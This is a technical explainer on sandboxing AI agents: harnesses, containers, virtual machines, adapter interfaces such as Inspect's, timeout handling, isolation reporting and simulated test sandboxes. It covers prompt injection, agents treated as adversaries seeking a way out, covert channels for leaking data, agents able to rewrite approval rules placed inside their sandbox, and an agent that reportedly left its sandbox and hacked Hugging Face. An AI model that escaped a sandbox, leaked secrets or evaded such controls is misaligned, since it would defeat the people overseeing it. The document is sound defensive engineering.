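# Sandbox adapters for AI agents: simulated test sandboxes and operating-system isolation

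## Tool calls, untrusted code and what a sandbox is for

An AI agent is a language model that acts through another program. The model picks an action, the program carries it out and returns the result, and the model picks the next action. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) adopts the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The actions are ordinary computing tasks, such as running a command, editing a file or querying a database. A sandbox is a separate environment for these actions, and a sandbox adapter is the interface the surrounding program uses to send them there. Some sandboxes are simulations for tests, while others are real barriers that an operating system, a hypervisor or a language runtime enforces.

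### From the model's request to a running program

A tool call is a model's structured request to use an operation, which the model does not run itself. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the documentation for the company's Claude models, describes a contract in which the developer lists the available operations and the shape of their inputs, and the model can respond with a request to use one of them. For a shell tool, Anthropic's *bash tool* page gives an example with a single field, "command", containing `ls -la *.py`, which lists the Python files in a directory. At this point the tool call is a few dozen characters of data, and no machine has run the command.

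The program that receives a tool call is the harness. It sends the conversation to the model, gets a tool call back, runs it, adds the output to the conversation and sends everything again, until the model stops requesting tools or something else, such as a length limit, ends the loop. Anthropic runs a few tools, such as web search, on its own servers, but in the vast majority of cases the developer's code runs the tool. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) also lists step limits, cost ceilings, approval gates and logs among the harness's duties. OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents* documentation calls the harness the control plane, calls the place where commands run "compute", and favours keeping the two separate.

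Without a sandbox, the harness starts a shell on the developer's own machine. The shell is a process, a running program with its own memory and its own list of open files. It reads the directory, finds the names that end in `.py`, and starts another process, `ls`, which looks up and prints each file's size, owner and date. Both processes reach the disk through system calls, which are requests to the kernel, the core of the operating system that controls all access to hardware, files and the network. The kernel checks each request against the permissions of the account that the process belongs to, and either carries it out or returns an error. Pirch and colleagues note that almost every attempt to read stored data on a Unix-like system goes through one system call, `read`.

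The kernel decides what a command can open based on the account it runs under, and the system call doesn't record whether a person or a model wrote the command. The harness usually runs under the developer's account and the shell inherits that account, so a command from the model can open whatever the developer can, including login keys and saved browser sessions.

A container is a group of processes with its own view of files, users and network. Linux creates it with two kernel features. Namespaces give the group its own process numbers, file mounts, user IDs and network interfaces, and control groups cap its use of memory and processor time. The developer's keys do not appear in the container's file system unless somebody puts them there. But when `ls` runs in a container, its system calls still go to the host's kernel, which also serves everything else on the machine. In a virtual machine,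 `ls` makes its system calls to a separate guest kernel instead. That kernel runs on virtual hardware presented by a hypervisor, a program that divides one physical computer into several simulated ones.

### Why the code counts as untrusted

The developer in this example and her task are trustworthy, but the commands may not be, because she did not write them and often will not read them before they run.

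Generated code can cause damage by mistake, without an attacker. *AgentBay* (2025), which describes a sandbox that lets people take over from an agent, says such code may contain bugs, infinite loops, resource leaks or a command to delete the whole file system.

Prompt injection is text in material the agent reads (a web page, an email, a comment in a source file) that steers the agent into actions its user did not ask for. It works because a language model receives instructions and data in one stream of text. Pirch and colleagues examined four open-source agents that run on users' own machines (OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw) and found that all four put trusted and untrusted data into a single shared context. They judge that making models resistant to prompt injection seems infeasible for the foreseeable future, so they treat the model as completely untrusted.

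The argument for sandboxing holds even if models get considerably better at ignoring such text. A safety rule in the model's instructions is also text and can be overridden by later text, whereas the kernel applies the same permission check regardless of what the model has read.

Agents also download other people's software. A model may invent a package name, and anyone who registers that name can then get code onto the machine. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026), a paper on a sandbox for coding agents on Apple computers, lists malware delivered through such hallucinated names among the known risks. Add-ons for the agents themselves can also carry malware. OpenClaw users can install "skills", bundles of instructions that sometimes include programs, and Pirch and colleagues cite a February 2026 finding by the malware-scanning service VirusTotal that hundreds of skills were malicious.

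Finally, an agent may pursue a goal beyond its instructions. In the best-known case, in 2026, an OpenAI agent system got out of its sandbox and, in Prasakis's description, inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

The threat model in Prasakis's *SideKernel* treats the agent as an adversary with full privileges inside the sandbox, regardless of why it is hostile. One barrier then covers both honest mistakes and hijacked agents, but it has to meet the strictest requirements. A developer who worries about a stray deletion needs far less protection than one who expects the code to search for a way out, and much of the disagreement over sandboxes is about which of these two developers the sandbox is meant to serve.

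Many users run coding agents without a sandbox. In an informal survey, Prasakis found that fewer than 40% of the 68 respondents who used coding agents ran them in one. The respondents came from Prasakis's professional network, a startup community and university forums, so the figure is only suggestive, as Prasakis acknowledges.

### What a sandbox protects, and the confinement problem

A sandbox protects secrets, the integrity of data, and the availability of the machine. Secrets are passwords, keys and private files that could leak. Integrity means that files and programs stay as their owner left them. Availability means that the computer keeps working, which a runaway loop or an attack can prevent. *AgentBay* mentions fork bombs, which are programs that copy themselves until the machine can't start any others.

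Prasakis draws a "south" boundary between the sandbox and the host, which guards the host against malware and deleted files, and a "north" boundary between the sandbox and the network, which guards against data leaving. The north boundary also protects other people's machines, which a hostile agent could otherwise attack from the sandbox. Limits on memory, processor time and the length of a command protect availability.

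The south boundary in *SideKernel* covers only the files that the user has not shared with the sandbox by mounting them. An agent that has to edit a project needs write access to it, so it can also ruin the project. A backup or version control helps with that risk, but stronger isolation doesn't.

Secrets are the hardest of the three, for a reason Butler Lampson (1973) described in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*. He imagined a customer who runs somebody else's program, a "service", on private data. He thought people already knew well enough how to prevent unauthorized access, but he worried about a service that had legitimate access to the data and passed it on to the program's owner. He called preventing this the confinement problem, and he saw that a leak is worse than a wrong answer because it generally leaves the customer no evidence. The same is true of agents, since people notice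 a missing folder but a copied key looks exactly as it did before.

Lampson then listed ways the service could leak the data. It can store the data until the service's owner next calls it, write a file that the owner may read, or send a message to another process. It can also encode information in the bill for its work, or vary its load on the machine in a pattern that another program observes. He sorted the channels into storage channels, legitimate channels such as the bill, and covert channels, which nobody intended for communication.

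Total isolation would close all these channels, because a confined program without memory that calls no other program cannot leak. Lampson dismissed this as impractical because it forbids even requests to the supervisor, the counterpart of today's kernel. His weaker rule lets a confined program call programs the customer trusts, and requires any other program it calls to be confined too. For an agent, the package installer and the test runner it launches therefore belong inside the same sandbox as its own commands. For the remaining channels, he proposed that the customer determine what goes into them and the supervisor enforce it, for instance by slowing the program down. Where that is too inefficient, the customer can settle for a limit on how much leaks. He doubted that anyone would find a rigorous way to identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity.

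Agents make Lampson's confinement problem worse in two ways. Many agents keep notes from one session to the next, while Lampson started with a program that has no memory between calls. The result of every tool call also has to go back to the model, often over the network to another company's servers, so at least one legitimate channel must stay open for the agent to work.

### Two purposes under one word

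A sandbox can serve two purposes. One is to contain harm. The other is to make runs repeatable, so that each starts from the same state and leaves nothing behind for the next. Many sandboxes exist for tests, where repeatability may be the main concern.

Sandboxes often provide both security and reproducibility. Zhou and colleagues write that sandboxing limits what the agent can read and change, and also provides the reproducibility that makes failures diagnosable. *Blueprint First, Model Second* (2025), which proposes a framework for running agents in fixed workflows, names security and reproducibility as the two aims of its runtime. One common method provides some of each. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a test system starts a fresh container from a known image for each episode and destroys it at the end.

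But a sandbox can serve one of these purposes without the other. *UniACE* (2026), a framework for evaluating agents, has an offline mode that fixes the content available to the agent, so that changes in the outside world don't affect the comparison. This makes tests repeatable, which would be useful even if the agent were harmless. The two purposes are easy to confuse. *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026) presents an Ubuntu system in a Docker container as a general workspace for models, and states that the container ensures isolation and so makes generated code safe to run. The container does give every task the same starting point, but that doesn't establish that it isolates the code well enough, and Prasakis rates containers below virtual machines with their own kernels.

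*FDE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents configure software for deployment, draws this distinction more carefully. When an agent submits its work, the harness collects only the files that the task declared in advance, tears down the live environment, lays those files over clean originals in a new sandbox and runs hidden checks there. The agent's other changes don't affect the score. To contain the agent, the benchmark logs its network traffic and allows it to reach only certain package registries. However, this isolation is meant to prevent "accidental and opportunistic access", and the grader's own builds had unrestricted network access. That is reasonable for a benchmark, but it would be a poor choice for a machine that holds sensitive data such as a company's payroll.

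*FDE-Bench* calls its clean originals "fixtures", a term from software testing. *About fixtures*, in the manual for the widely used Python testing tool pytest, defines a fixture as a defined, reliable and consistent context for tests, such as a database with known parameters or a prepared dataset. But in *TestFixtureAttribute*, part of the documentation for the .NET testing tool NUnit, a fixture is the class that contains the tests. *Disambiguating a test fixture*, a 2009 post on the programming blog Los Techies, complained about how much one tool could shape a programmer's idea of the term.

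A fixture sandbox here means a test stand-in that returns prepared or simulated results and enforces no isolation of its own. The term extends the pytest meaning of "fixture" from the data to the whole execution environment. If the harness passes it `ls -la *.py`, it may return three file names that a programmer wrote in advance. No shell starts, and the kernel receives no system calls for the command. The deletion command from *AgentBay* would be just as harmless, provided that the stand-in simulates it rather than passing it to a real shell.

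That leaves four options for handling an agent's commands. The first is to simulate them in tests, returning prepared results without running any agent code. The second is to restrict programs on the host's own kernel, using containers or rules on which files and system calls a process may use. The third is to run the agent's code in a virtual machine with a separate kernel, often a microVM, which is a stripped-down virtual machine that starts quickly and uses little memory. The fourth is to run the code inside a language runtime, such as one for WebAssembly, a portable format for compiled programs, that gives the code no access to files or the network until the harness grants it.

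## What a sandbox adapter should provide

A developer may simulate an agent's commands in tests and later run the same agent in a container or a virtual machine. A sandbox adapter lets the developer switch between these environments without rewriting the agent's tools. The tools call one interface, and each kind of environment has its own implementation of that interface, called a provider.

Inspect, an open-source framework for testing AI models, has one of the most detailed public versions of such an interface. It comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. UK AISI's *Sandboxes* lists what a developer must supply to add a provider, which is a Python class derived from `SandboxEnvironment`. The class has methods for running commands, moving files, and creating and removing the environment. Inspect includes two providers, and six more exist as separate packages, including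 one for Kubernetes clusters and one for virtual machines.

### Running a command

The `exec` method takes a command as a list of strings, such as `["ls", "-la"]`. No shell interprets the list, so a tool that needs to expand a pattern such as `*.py` must call a shell explicitly, with `["bash", "-c", "ls -la *.py"]`. The caller can also set the working directory, environment variables, user account and a time limit in seconds, and can supply text for the program's standard input. The result contains a return code, a success flag and separate text streams for normal output and error messages.

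An adapter should treat a failing command as an ordinary result. If the agent runs a test suite and two tests fail, the return code is nonzero, and the model needs to see the failures to fix them. The adapter should raise an exception only when the command couldn't run or didn't finish.

A provider often has to run the command through a helper program, for instance to enforce the time limit or switch users. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.util*, the reference for Inspect's programming interface, requires providers to start such helpers from a fixed system location, because the agent may have changed where the sandbox looks for programs and the helper may run as root, the account with full privileges.

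### Files and the size of output

`write_file` and `read_file` move text or raw bytes into and out of the sandbox, and `write_file` creates missing parent directories. `read_file` should preserve line endings, since a silent conversion would change files that a test later compares.

Both methods accept a user account. Inspect doesn't detect which account the agent's commands run under, so a tool that runs them under a restricted account has to name the same account when it reads or writes on the agent's behalf. If it names none, the sandbox uses its default account, which is root in many containers. According to UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026), file reads in Docker used Docker's privileged copy function until release 0.3.286 in late October 2026, so they bypassed the permissions that applied to the agent's own commands. AISI describes the change as deliberate security tightening and accepted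 that it would break some existing code.

By default, Inspect limits command output to 10 MB per stream and file reads to 100 MB, so that a runaway program cannot fill the harness's memory with text. Reading a file over the limit always raises an error. When a command prints too much, however, the built-in providers keep only the end of the output and report success. UK AISI's *Sandboxing*, the guide for people who write evaluations, warns that the result may be silently incomplete, which is a particular problem for tools that parse structured data such as JSON. To avoid this, a tool can have the command write its output to a file and then read the file.

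Deep Agents, LangChain's agent framework, handles long output more openly. When output is too large, the result includes a notice, and the harness saves the full text to a file and prompts the agent to read it in pieces.

### When thirty seconds run out

Suppose a benchmark asks a model to write a program, and the scorer runs the program with a 30-second limit and gets a timeout. The program may contain an endless loop, in which case the answer is wrong. Or Docker's background service, which starts and watches the containers, may have stopped responding. In that case, the program may have been correct and finished in two seconds.

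Inspect's timeout error has a `reason` field for this. The provider fills it in, and each scorer can handle it differently. AISI gives example code for a scorer that counts overruns as wrong answers and describes a stricter variant.

| Reason | What happened, as far as the provider can tell | AISI's example scorer | Stricter scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "command" | The command ran past its own deadline | Wrong answer | Wrong answer |
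| "no_response" | The provider's separate, later wait for the sandbox expired, and the command may still be running | Infrastructure error | Infrastructure error |
| "unknown" | The provider can't tell, for example because one timer covers both the command and the connection | Infrastructure error | Infrastructure error |
| unset | The provider does not classify timeouts | Wrong answer | Infrastructure error |

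The Docker provider can tell the cases apart because it runs two timers. If the timer inside the container expires, it stops the program and the provider reports "command". The timer on the host limits how long the provider waits for the Docker service, and if it expires, the provider reports "no_response". A provider with a single timer may report "command" only if that timer directly stops the program and nothing else could explain the expiry.

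The two scorers differ only when a timeout's reason is unset. Before the reason field existed, scorers of this kind counted every timeout as a wrong answer, and the example keeps that behaviour for older providers. The stricter scorer never counts an unexplained timeout as a wrong answer, but with an older provider it also records every endless loop as an error.

Suppose a model writes 200 programs and 120 are right, so its true score is 60%. The container service stalls during ten runs, and six of those ten programs were right. Counting the stalls as wrong answers gives 114 out of 200, or 57%, and a three-point drop is enough to change the order of two models on a leaderboard. Leaving the stalls out gives 114 out of 190, which is 60% again. But leaving them out is fair only if they happen at random. A program that exhausts the machine's memory may cause the stall itself, and that run should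 count as a wrong answer.

AISI allows a provider to infer "command" from signs such as exit codes and elapsed time. NVIDIA is more cautious in *Sandbox API*, its documentation of the sandbox interface in NeMo Gym, the company's software for training and testing agents. Exit code 137 means that something killed the process, and programmers often assume that memory ran out. NVIDIA warns that neither this code nor a kill close to the deadline establishes the cause. Its providers are to pass on the evidence, and the caller decides what it means for the score. NVIDIA adds that an infrastructure failure alone does not justify a zero reward. A false zero does more harm in training than on a leaderboard, because it pushes the model away from something it did correctly. Eight of NVIDIA's nine built-in providers, including the one for Docker, have yet to migrate to the new rules.

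Retries are also dangerous because the original command may still be running. If a provider's container service is unreliable, Inspect lets the provider repeat a command after a timeout, at most twice, with up to 60 seconds for the first retry and 30 for the second. Suppose Docker starts a command that adds an order to a database, then stops responding. The order may already be in the database, and two retries could put three orders there. The Docker provider doesn't retry when it detects that the command itself exceeded its time limit, but it may retry after a silent failure. Retries are on by default, so a caller who knows that a command has side effects has to turn them off with `timeout_retry=False`. A harness generally can't tell from a model's command whether running it twice is harmless, so it seems better to turn retries off for every command the model writes.

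### Errors for the model and errors for the operator

Inspect lists the errors that each method is expected to raise, such as a missing file, a lack of permission or a path that turns out to be a directory. A tool can handle these errors itself or pass them to the model, which can then try something else, as it would after a failed test.

Other failures have nothing to do with the model's work, such as a network fault between the harness and a remote container. Inspect doesn't show these to the model, and instead marks the sample (one test item with its own sandbox) as failed with an error. If the model saw the error, it might use the rest of its budget trying to repair a connection it can't reach.

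Inspect makes an exception when a provider can't start a command because the sandbox is no longer running. The tool call returns an error of type "sandbox_unavailable", and the sample continues. The model may learn that the sandbox is gone, but AISI forbids tools to present the provider's own failure, such as an error message from Docker, as the command's output.

### Set-up and clean-up

Some preparation is slow and the same for every sample, such as downloading or building a container image. Inspect does this once per configuration by calling `task_init`. It then calls `sample_init` for each sample to create a fresh sandbox, copies in the sample's files and runs any set-up script. A task with 100 samples and one configuration therefore builds its image once and creates 100 sandboxes. By default, the Docker provider limits the number of sandboxes running at once to twice the number of processors,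 because too many containers make the Docker service unstable.

Clean-up mirrors this, with `sample_cleanup` after each sample and `task_cleanup` at the end. Pressing Ctrl+C may stop `sample_cleanup` halfway and leave containers running, so `task_cleanup` has to keep its own list of running environments and remove whatever is left. If that also fails, the user can remove everything later with `inspect sandbox cleanup`. A switch keeps the sandboxes for debugging, and the provider then prints their identifiers and the commands that remove them.

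Even a carefully designed adapter can fail to clean up in some cases. Until release 0.3.267 in September 2026, cancelling a sample while Inspect was still copying files in or running the set-up script skipped `sample_cleanup`, which could leave sandboxes behind on some providers. Abandoned sandboxes cost money on hosted services, as LangChain points out, and they may still hold private data or running programs. With a time-to-live, the hosting service deletes the sandbox after a set period, even if the harness crashed before cleaning up. NVIDIA includes a field for this, which applies "when supported by the provider".

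### How four other interfaces differ

Inspect is designed for tests, where each sample should start clean. In a product, a user may also want to return to the same files the next day or look at a website that the agent has built.

OpenAI designed the sandbox part of its Agents SDK around such work. A manifest describes a fresh workspace, including its files, code repositories, storage mounts, environment variables and user accounts. Paths in the manifest are relative to the workspace and can't point outside it, so the same manifest works on a laptop, in Docker and with a hosted service. The developer picks the provider when starting a run, without changing the agent's definition. If the agent starts a web server, the provider can expose its port, and the application gets an address where a person can inspect the result.

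The SDK saves three kinds of state separately. If an agent drafts a report and then waits overnight for a manager's approval, the harness's run state records the conversation, the pending approval and which agent was active. The session state lets the harness reconnect to the same sandbox in the morning. A snapshot is a copy of the workspace's contents, excluding mounted remote storage, that the harness can use to fill a new sandbox.

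When a run starts, the SDK uses a live session if the developer passes one. Otherwise it looks for session state stored in the run state, then for session state that the developer supplies separately. It creates a new sandbox from the manifest only if it finds none of these. The manifest applies only to new sandboxes, so a developer who removes a storage mount from it and then resumes yesterday's session will find the mount still there. A snapshot can also preserve unwanted data, such as a password in a temporary file or a script that a hijacked agent planted. OpenAI advises developers to avoid saving secrets and to mark sensitive manifest entries so that the SDK rebuilds them each time.

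AI SDK, a TypeScript toolkit for applications that use language models, has a smaller interface that is still labeled experimental. Its *Experimental_SandboxSession* defines `run` for commands that finish, `spawn` for long-running processes, and methods for reading, writing, listing and deleting files. The options don't include a time limit, so the application has to run its own timer and pass an abort signal, which the provider "can use to cancel the command". The timer can't distinguish a slow program from a dead connection unless the developer builds that in.

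Strands Agents' *Sandbox* documents a toolkit for Python and TypeScript in which every provider implements the same six operations: running a shell command, running code through an interpreter, and reading, writing, deleting and listing files. The toolkit includes two providers, one for Docker and one for remote machines over SSH. Strands Agents' *strands.sandbox.base* shows that there is no time limit unless the caller sets one. When a limit expires, the error includes whatever the program had printed before it was killed, according to Strands Agents' *strands.sandbox.errors*, which helps the model find where its program got stuck. Inspect also provides partial output, with a warning that it doesn't show which kind of timeout occurred.

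In both AI SDK and Strands, file changes persist between commands, but a change of directory does not. An agent that runs `cd project` in one call and `ls` in the next will list the wrong directory, so the tool description given to the model should include this limitation.

LangChain has the fewest requirements for a provider, which must supply only `execute`, a method that runs a shell command. A shared base class uses `execute` to run small scripts in the sandbox that read, write, edit and search files. This makes it easy to add a provider, but the file operations depend on programs inside the sandbox, which the agent may have altered. For the application's own file transfers, LangChain has separate upload and download methods that use the hosting service's file interface instead of a shell. A developer who needs a reliable copy of the agent's output should use those methods and still treat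 the contents as untrusted.

LangChain also lets the developer choose how long a sandbox lasts. By default, each conversation has its own, but all conversations with the same assistant can share one instead. Sharing avoids repeated installation, but files pile up and one hijacked conversation can affect the next.

### Where the harness should run

The harness can stay outside the sandbox and send commands in, or the whole agent program can run inside. Inspect and Strands keep the harness outside, and OpenAI and LangChain also support this approach.

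The main reason to keep the harness outside the sandbox is that a harness inside it leaves its approval rules, its logs and the model's API key in the same environment as the model's commands. Approval rules don't constrain an agent that can rewrite them. OpenAI objects to this placement because it puts orchestration and model-directed execution "in the same compute boundary". UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* adds that the separation makes it easier to switch permissions and to move a riskier evaluation to a stronger sandbox.

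There are also practical benefits. LangChain mentions that an agent keeps its state if a sandbox crashes, that it can use several sandboxes in parallel, and that developers can update it without rebuilding an image. However, each call to a remote sandbox adds a network delay, which becomes noticeable when an agent makes hundreds of small file reads.

Running the harness inside the sandbox is convenient because the agent and its files are together, as on a developer's own machine. OpenAI considers this set-up handy for prototypes, and it is also the natural way to run a finished coding agent that expects a local shell and local files. But someone has to build an image that contains the agent and a channel for communicating with it, and LangChain warns that the keys have to be kept inside the sandbox.

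That last drawback can be partly avoided. Inspect has a bridge that relays model requests from agent programs inside a sandbox to the evaluation process outside, so the model key can stay with that process. The bridge can also offer the agent tools that run on the host. The final decision about running these tools stays outside the sandbox, and by default the bridge refuses any call to them that the model didn't propose.

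A harness that runs outside the sandbox can still be attacked, because it reads everything the sandbox sends back and a hostile agent controls much of that. AISI acknowledges that sandboxed agents may in future try to attack Inspect's own Python code this way. According to the changelog, until release 0.3.281 in October 2026 the Docker provider unpacked archives on the host even though the agent controlled their contents. The provider should have handled this untrusted data inside the sandbox. The case for an outside harness is still much stronger when the agent may be hostile, because a harness inside the sandbox gives the agent direct access to everything it could otherwise reach only through such an attack.

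### The same calls without the isolation

All these interfaces describe what a provider does, such as running a command or returning a file, but they describe little of what it prevents. Programs that use them therefore can't detect differences in what providers prevent.

Inspect's built-in provider `local` has the same methods as the Docker provider, but it runs commands directly on the machine running the evaluation, in the same file system. One AISI page lists `local` as "no sandbox", and another advises using it only if the evaluation already runs inside another sandbox. OpenAI's Unix-local client takes the same manifest and agent as its Docker client. It creates a temporary workspace on the developer's macOS or Linux machine and deletes it after the run. OpenAI recommends starting with this client, but developers have to switch to Docker for container isolation. Paths in the manifest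 can't leave the workspace, but that rule doesn't stop a shell command from opening a file elsewhere.

A local provider, a virtual machine and a fixture sandbox with three prepared names can all return the same text for the earlier listing of Python files. The result therefore doesn't show the harness or the model what a more dangerous command could have reached. A type checker can't distinguish these providers either, because they all have the right methods with the right arguments. The danger is greatest when a developer tests with the local provider, forgets to change one line of configuration and then gives the agent untrusted material to read.

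The provider's name also isn't enough to tell whether a sandbox is offline, because two evaluations that both request "docker" can have different network access. If a developer supplies no Docker Compose file, Inspect generates one that blocks all network access. If the developer writes one, perhaps only to allow more memory, it completely replaces the generated file. Unless the new file also blocks network access, the sandbox can reach the internet, because Docker allows outbound access by default.

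A tool can also bypass the sandbox. AISI and AI SDK both warn that configuring a sandbox does not move a tool's own code into it. Only work the tool explicitly sends to the sandbox runs there, so a custom tool that downloads a web page does so from the harness's machine, regardless of the container's network settings.

Accepting an option and then ignoring it is a subtler version of the same fault. Inspect's local provider ignored requests to run a command as a different user until release 0.3.274 in October 2026, and now refuses them. In Strands, a custom provider that doesn't handle environment variables drops them, whereas AI SDK requires a provider to reject variables it can't set. Strands also has every provider accept unknown extra arguments, so that future versions can add new ones without breaking old code. If a new argument were a restriction, an old provider could accept it and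 run the command unrestricted. AISI foresaw this problem for file operations. It doesn't count accepting arbitrary arguments as support, and it requires a provider that can't act as the requested user to raise an error before touching a file.

### Providers that report their limits

In *adk-sandbox 0.8.3*, part of the Rust agent toolkit ADK-Rust, the interface requires each provider to implement a method that returns its capabilities. Five yes-or-no fields cover the time limit, the memory limit, and isolation of the network, file system and environment variables. *adk-sandbox 2.2.0* compares two providers. The process provider, which starts ordinary processes, enforces the time limit and hides the host's environment variables, but does not limit memory, network access or file access. The WebAssembly provider enforces all five. Developers can strengthen the process provider with the operating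 system's own restrictions, and there are separate errors for when the enforcing mechanism is missing and when it fails to apply. Each request must state a time limit because the toolkit has no default.

ADK-Rust also compares these capabilities with what the developer asked for in a *SandboxPolicy*, which has settings for the network, files, environment variables, running time and output. If a provider can't enforce a control that the developer requested, it rejects the execution. This is called failing closed, and it would have caught the mistake of the developer who forgot to replace the local provider.

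However, a provider without isolation can still pass the check. ADK-Rust includes a policy for such providers, `host_local`, which permits network access and requires no control over files. Code run this way has the same access to files and network as the host process, although the policy's file setting reads "None". Someone who reads only the policy in a log could easily think the code had no access to files, so the log should also record the limits actually in force.

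The capability fields are also claims by whoever wrote the provider. According to ADK-Rust's *BackendCapabilities*, they let callers distinguish what a provider claims from what it can guarantee, but the code compiles even if a field is wrongly set to true. Only a test that tries to cross the boundary can establish that a provider's isolation works. Yes-or-no fields also leave out useful detail. AISI's sandboxing protocol classifies isolation on separate scales for the tools the model may use, the protection of the host and access to the network. A useful report would name the mechanism and the setting on each scale, for example "network: only the company's package mirror" instead of "network isolation: true".

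Erlang ADK, an Erlang toolkit, withholds more from the provider. Its *External sandbox code execution* describes a layer that checks each request before it reaches the adapter. The example configuration limits the code to 65,536 bytes, the accompanying files to 16 and the run to 30 seconds. The layer rejects unknown fields and suspicious file paths. It passes on a few selected identifiers for the call, but no credentials or session data. If the adapter crashes or returns too much, the model gets an error instead of a result. Erlang ADK leaves the isolation itself to the adapter but lists what a production sandbox should have, including a network that is off by default, no access to the host's files, clean-up after every outcome and execution identifiers that an auditor can follow.

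LangChain tells developers never to put secrets, even short-lived credentials, inside a sandbox. Tools outside the sandbox can use the secrets instead, or a proxy can add them to outgoing requests.

The audit record has to be stored outside the sandbox, since an agent with full control of the sandbox could edit a log kept there. For each tool call, the record should include the provider, the policy, the limits in force, the result and the reason for any timeout. Without this record, an operator who finds a leaked key can't tell which commands ran with network access.

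The table combines these requirements. The first seven rows make the adapter work, and the last five make its isolation visible and enforceable.

| Requirement | What the adapter should do | Existing example |
|---|---|---|
| Commands | Accept input, directory, environment, user and time limit, and return exit code and both output streams | UK AISI |
| Timeouts | Give the reason, return partial output, and never repeat a command with side effects | UK AISI for reasons, Strands Agents for partial output |
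| Files | Read and write with the permissions of the agent's account | UK AISI, since release 0.3.286 |
| Output limits | Cap output and tell the caller when text is missing | LangChain |
| Errors | Show the model its own mistakes and report infrastructure failures to the operator | UK AISI, NVIDIA |
| Life cycle | Start each job from a known state and clean up after success, failure and interruption | UK AISI |
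| Saved state | Keep the harness's state, the live session and saved files apart | OpenAI |
| Declared policy | State the permitted files, network access, environment variables and resources before the run | ADK-Rust |
| Effective limits | Report what the provider enforces in this run, with the mechanism and its settings | ADK-Rust, in yes-or-no form |
| Refusal | Reject a policy or an option that the provider can't honour | ADK-Rust, UK AISI for unsupported users |
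| Credentials withheld | Keep keys and session data in the harness | Erlang ADK, LangChain |
| Audit record | Log each execution outside the sandbox under its own identifier | Erlang ADK, for the identifiers |

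## The case for simulated sandboxes in testing

A developer who wants to know whether an agent will email a confidential file to a stranger has to give it the chance to do so. If the agent fails the test with a real mailbox, the file leaks, but in a fixture sandbox the email is only a row in a test database, which the developer can delete before running the test again. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI paper by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, similarly argues that an unreleased model able to act on live systems during its safety evaluation might cause the harms that the evaluation is meant to forecast.

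Live tools can also be slow, costly or unreliable during tests, according to *Environment simulation for evaluations* in the documentation for Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK). Real accounts hold private data that researchers can't publish, so others can't repeat their experiments. *MCP-Persona* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) simulates personal apps such as Slack and the Chinese office suite Lark partly for this reason. Simulation is also useful in training. *PhGPO* (2026), which trains models to plan long sequences of tool calls, uses simulated tools to get controlled feedback without side effects or outages.

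### Four ways to answer a tool call

Suppose an agent gets the task "Move the launch date in plan.md from 3 June to 10 June, and tell Maria." A competent agent makes three tool calls to list the files, edit `plan.md` and message Maria. A fixture sandbox can produce the results of these calls with canned responses, a stateful fake, recorded traffic or a language model.

Canned responses are results that a programmer wrote before the test. The listing returns `budget.csv` and `plan.md`, the edit returns "ok", and the message returns "sent". The fixture doesn't store the edit, so an agent that opens `plan.md` to check its work still finds 3 June. It would probably edit the file again, and might then score worse than an agent that never checked.

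Canned responses work better for simulating errors. In ADK, a developer attaches a list of prepared responses to a tool. When an agent calls the tool, ADK returns the first response in the list whose conditions are met. For example, a payment tool can return error 402 with the text "Payment declined," and a stock query can fail for a single product number. ADK can also delay a response by up to 120 seconds, so a developer can test how an agent handles a slow service.

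A simulated sandbox can also return errors at random, for instance in 30% of calls, to imitate a flaky service. This makes agents harder to compare, because an agent that makes five calls has a 17% chance of getting no errors. A fixed random seed solves this by producing the same pattern of errors in every run, as long as the agent makes the same calls.

By default, ADK runs the real version of any tool that isn't in the simulator's configuration, which is risky. A developer who simulates the payment tool but forgets the refund tool could issue real refunds during a test. For dangerous tests, a fixture should refuse to run any tool that the developer hasn't listed.

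A stateful fake is a small working program that imitates the real system and keeps the agent's changes. A fake file system can be a table in memory that pairs each path with the file's contents. Listing the files returns the paths, and an edit replaces the contents of one entry. A fake shell translates commands such as `ls` and `cat` into operations on the same table, and must return an error for any command its programmer didn't implement. Larger fakes use a database. *CLAWSBENCH* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026) includes fakes of Gmail, Google Calendar, Google Docs, Google Drive and Slack, each with its own SQLite database.

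With a stateful fake, the example runs as follows. The contents of `budget.csv` stay the same throughout.

| Call | Result returned to the agent | Contents of `plan.md` | Outbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first call | None | Launch: 3 June | Empty |
| List the files | `budget.csv`, `plan.md` | Launch: 3 June | Empty |
| Edit `plan.md` | ok | Launch: 10 June | Empty |
| Send a message | sent | Launch: 10 June | To Maria: "The launch is now 10 June." |

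The scorer compares the final state with a snapshot from before the first call. It checks that `plan.md` contains the new date, that `budget.csv` hasn't changed, and that the outbox holds exactly one message, addressed to Maria and with the right date. It ignores the agent's report and the order of the calls, so an agent that lists the files twice gets the same score. The harness then restores the snapshot for the next run.

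Li and colleagues score their tasks this way. Ordinary tasks get between 0 and 1, and a score of at least 0.8 counts as success. Safety tasks get between -1 and 1, with negative scores for harmful actions that the agent can't undo. Suppose `plan.md` also contained a planted instruction to send `budget.csv` to an outside address. An agent that did nothing would score 0. One that corrected the date but sent the budget would score below zero, because the leak outweighs the finished work.

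Replaying recorded traffic takes less programming than writing a fake. A recorder sits between the harness and the real service and saves each request with its response. During a test, the fixture looks up the agent's request and returns the saved response. This preserves the service's real formats and error messages, including details missing from its documentation.

Replay works well for the file listing because any agent sends much the same request. The message is harder to replay because its wording varies. If the recorded agent wrote "The launch is now 10 June." and the new agent writes "We launch on 10 June.", an exact lookup finds no match. The developer can make the fixture accept any wording, but it will then return "sent" for a message with the wrong date, so the scorer has to check the request itself. Williams and colleagues reuse the results of earlier agent runs and note that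 these help less when the new model takes a substantially different path.

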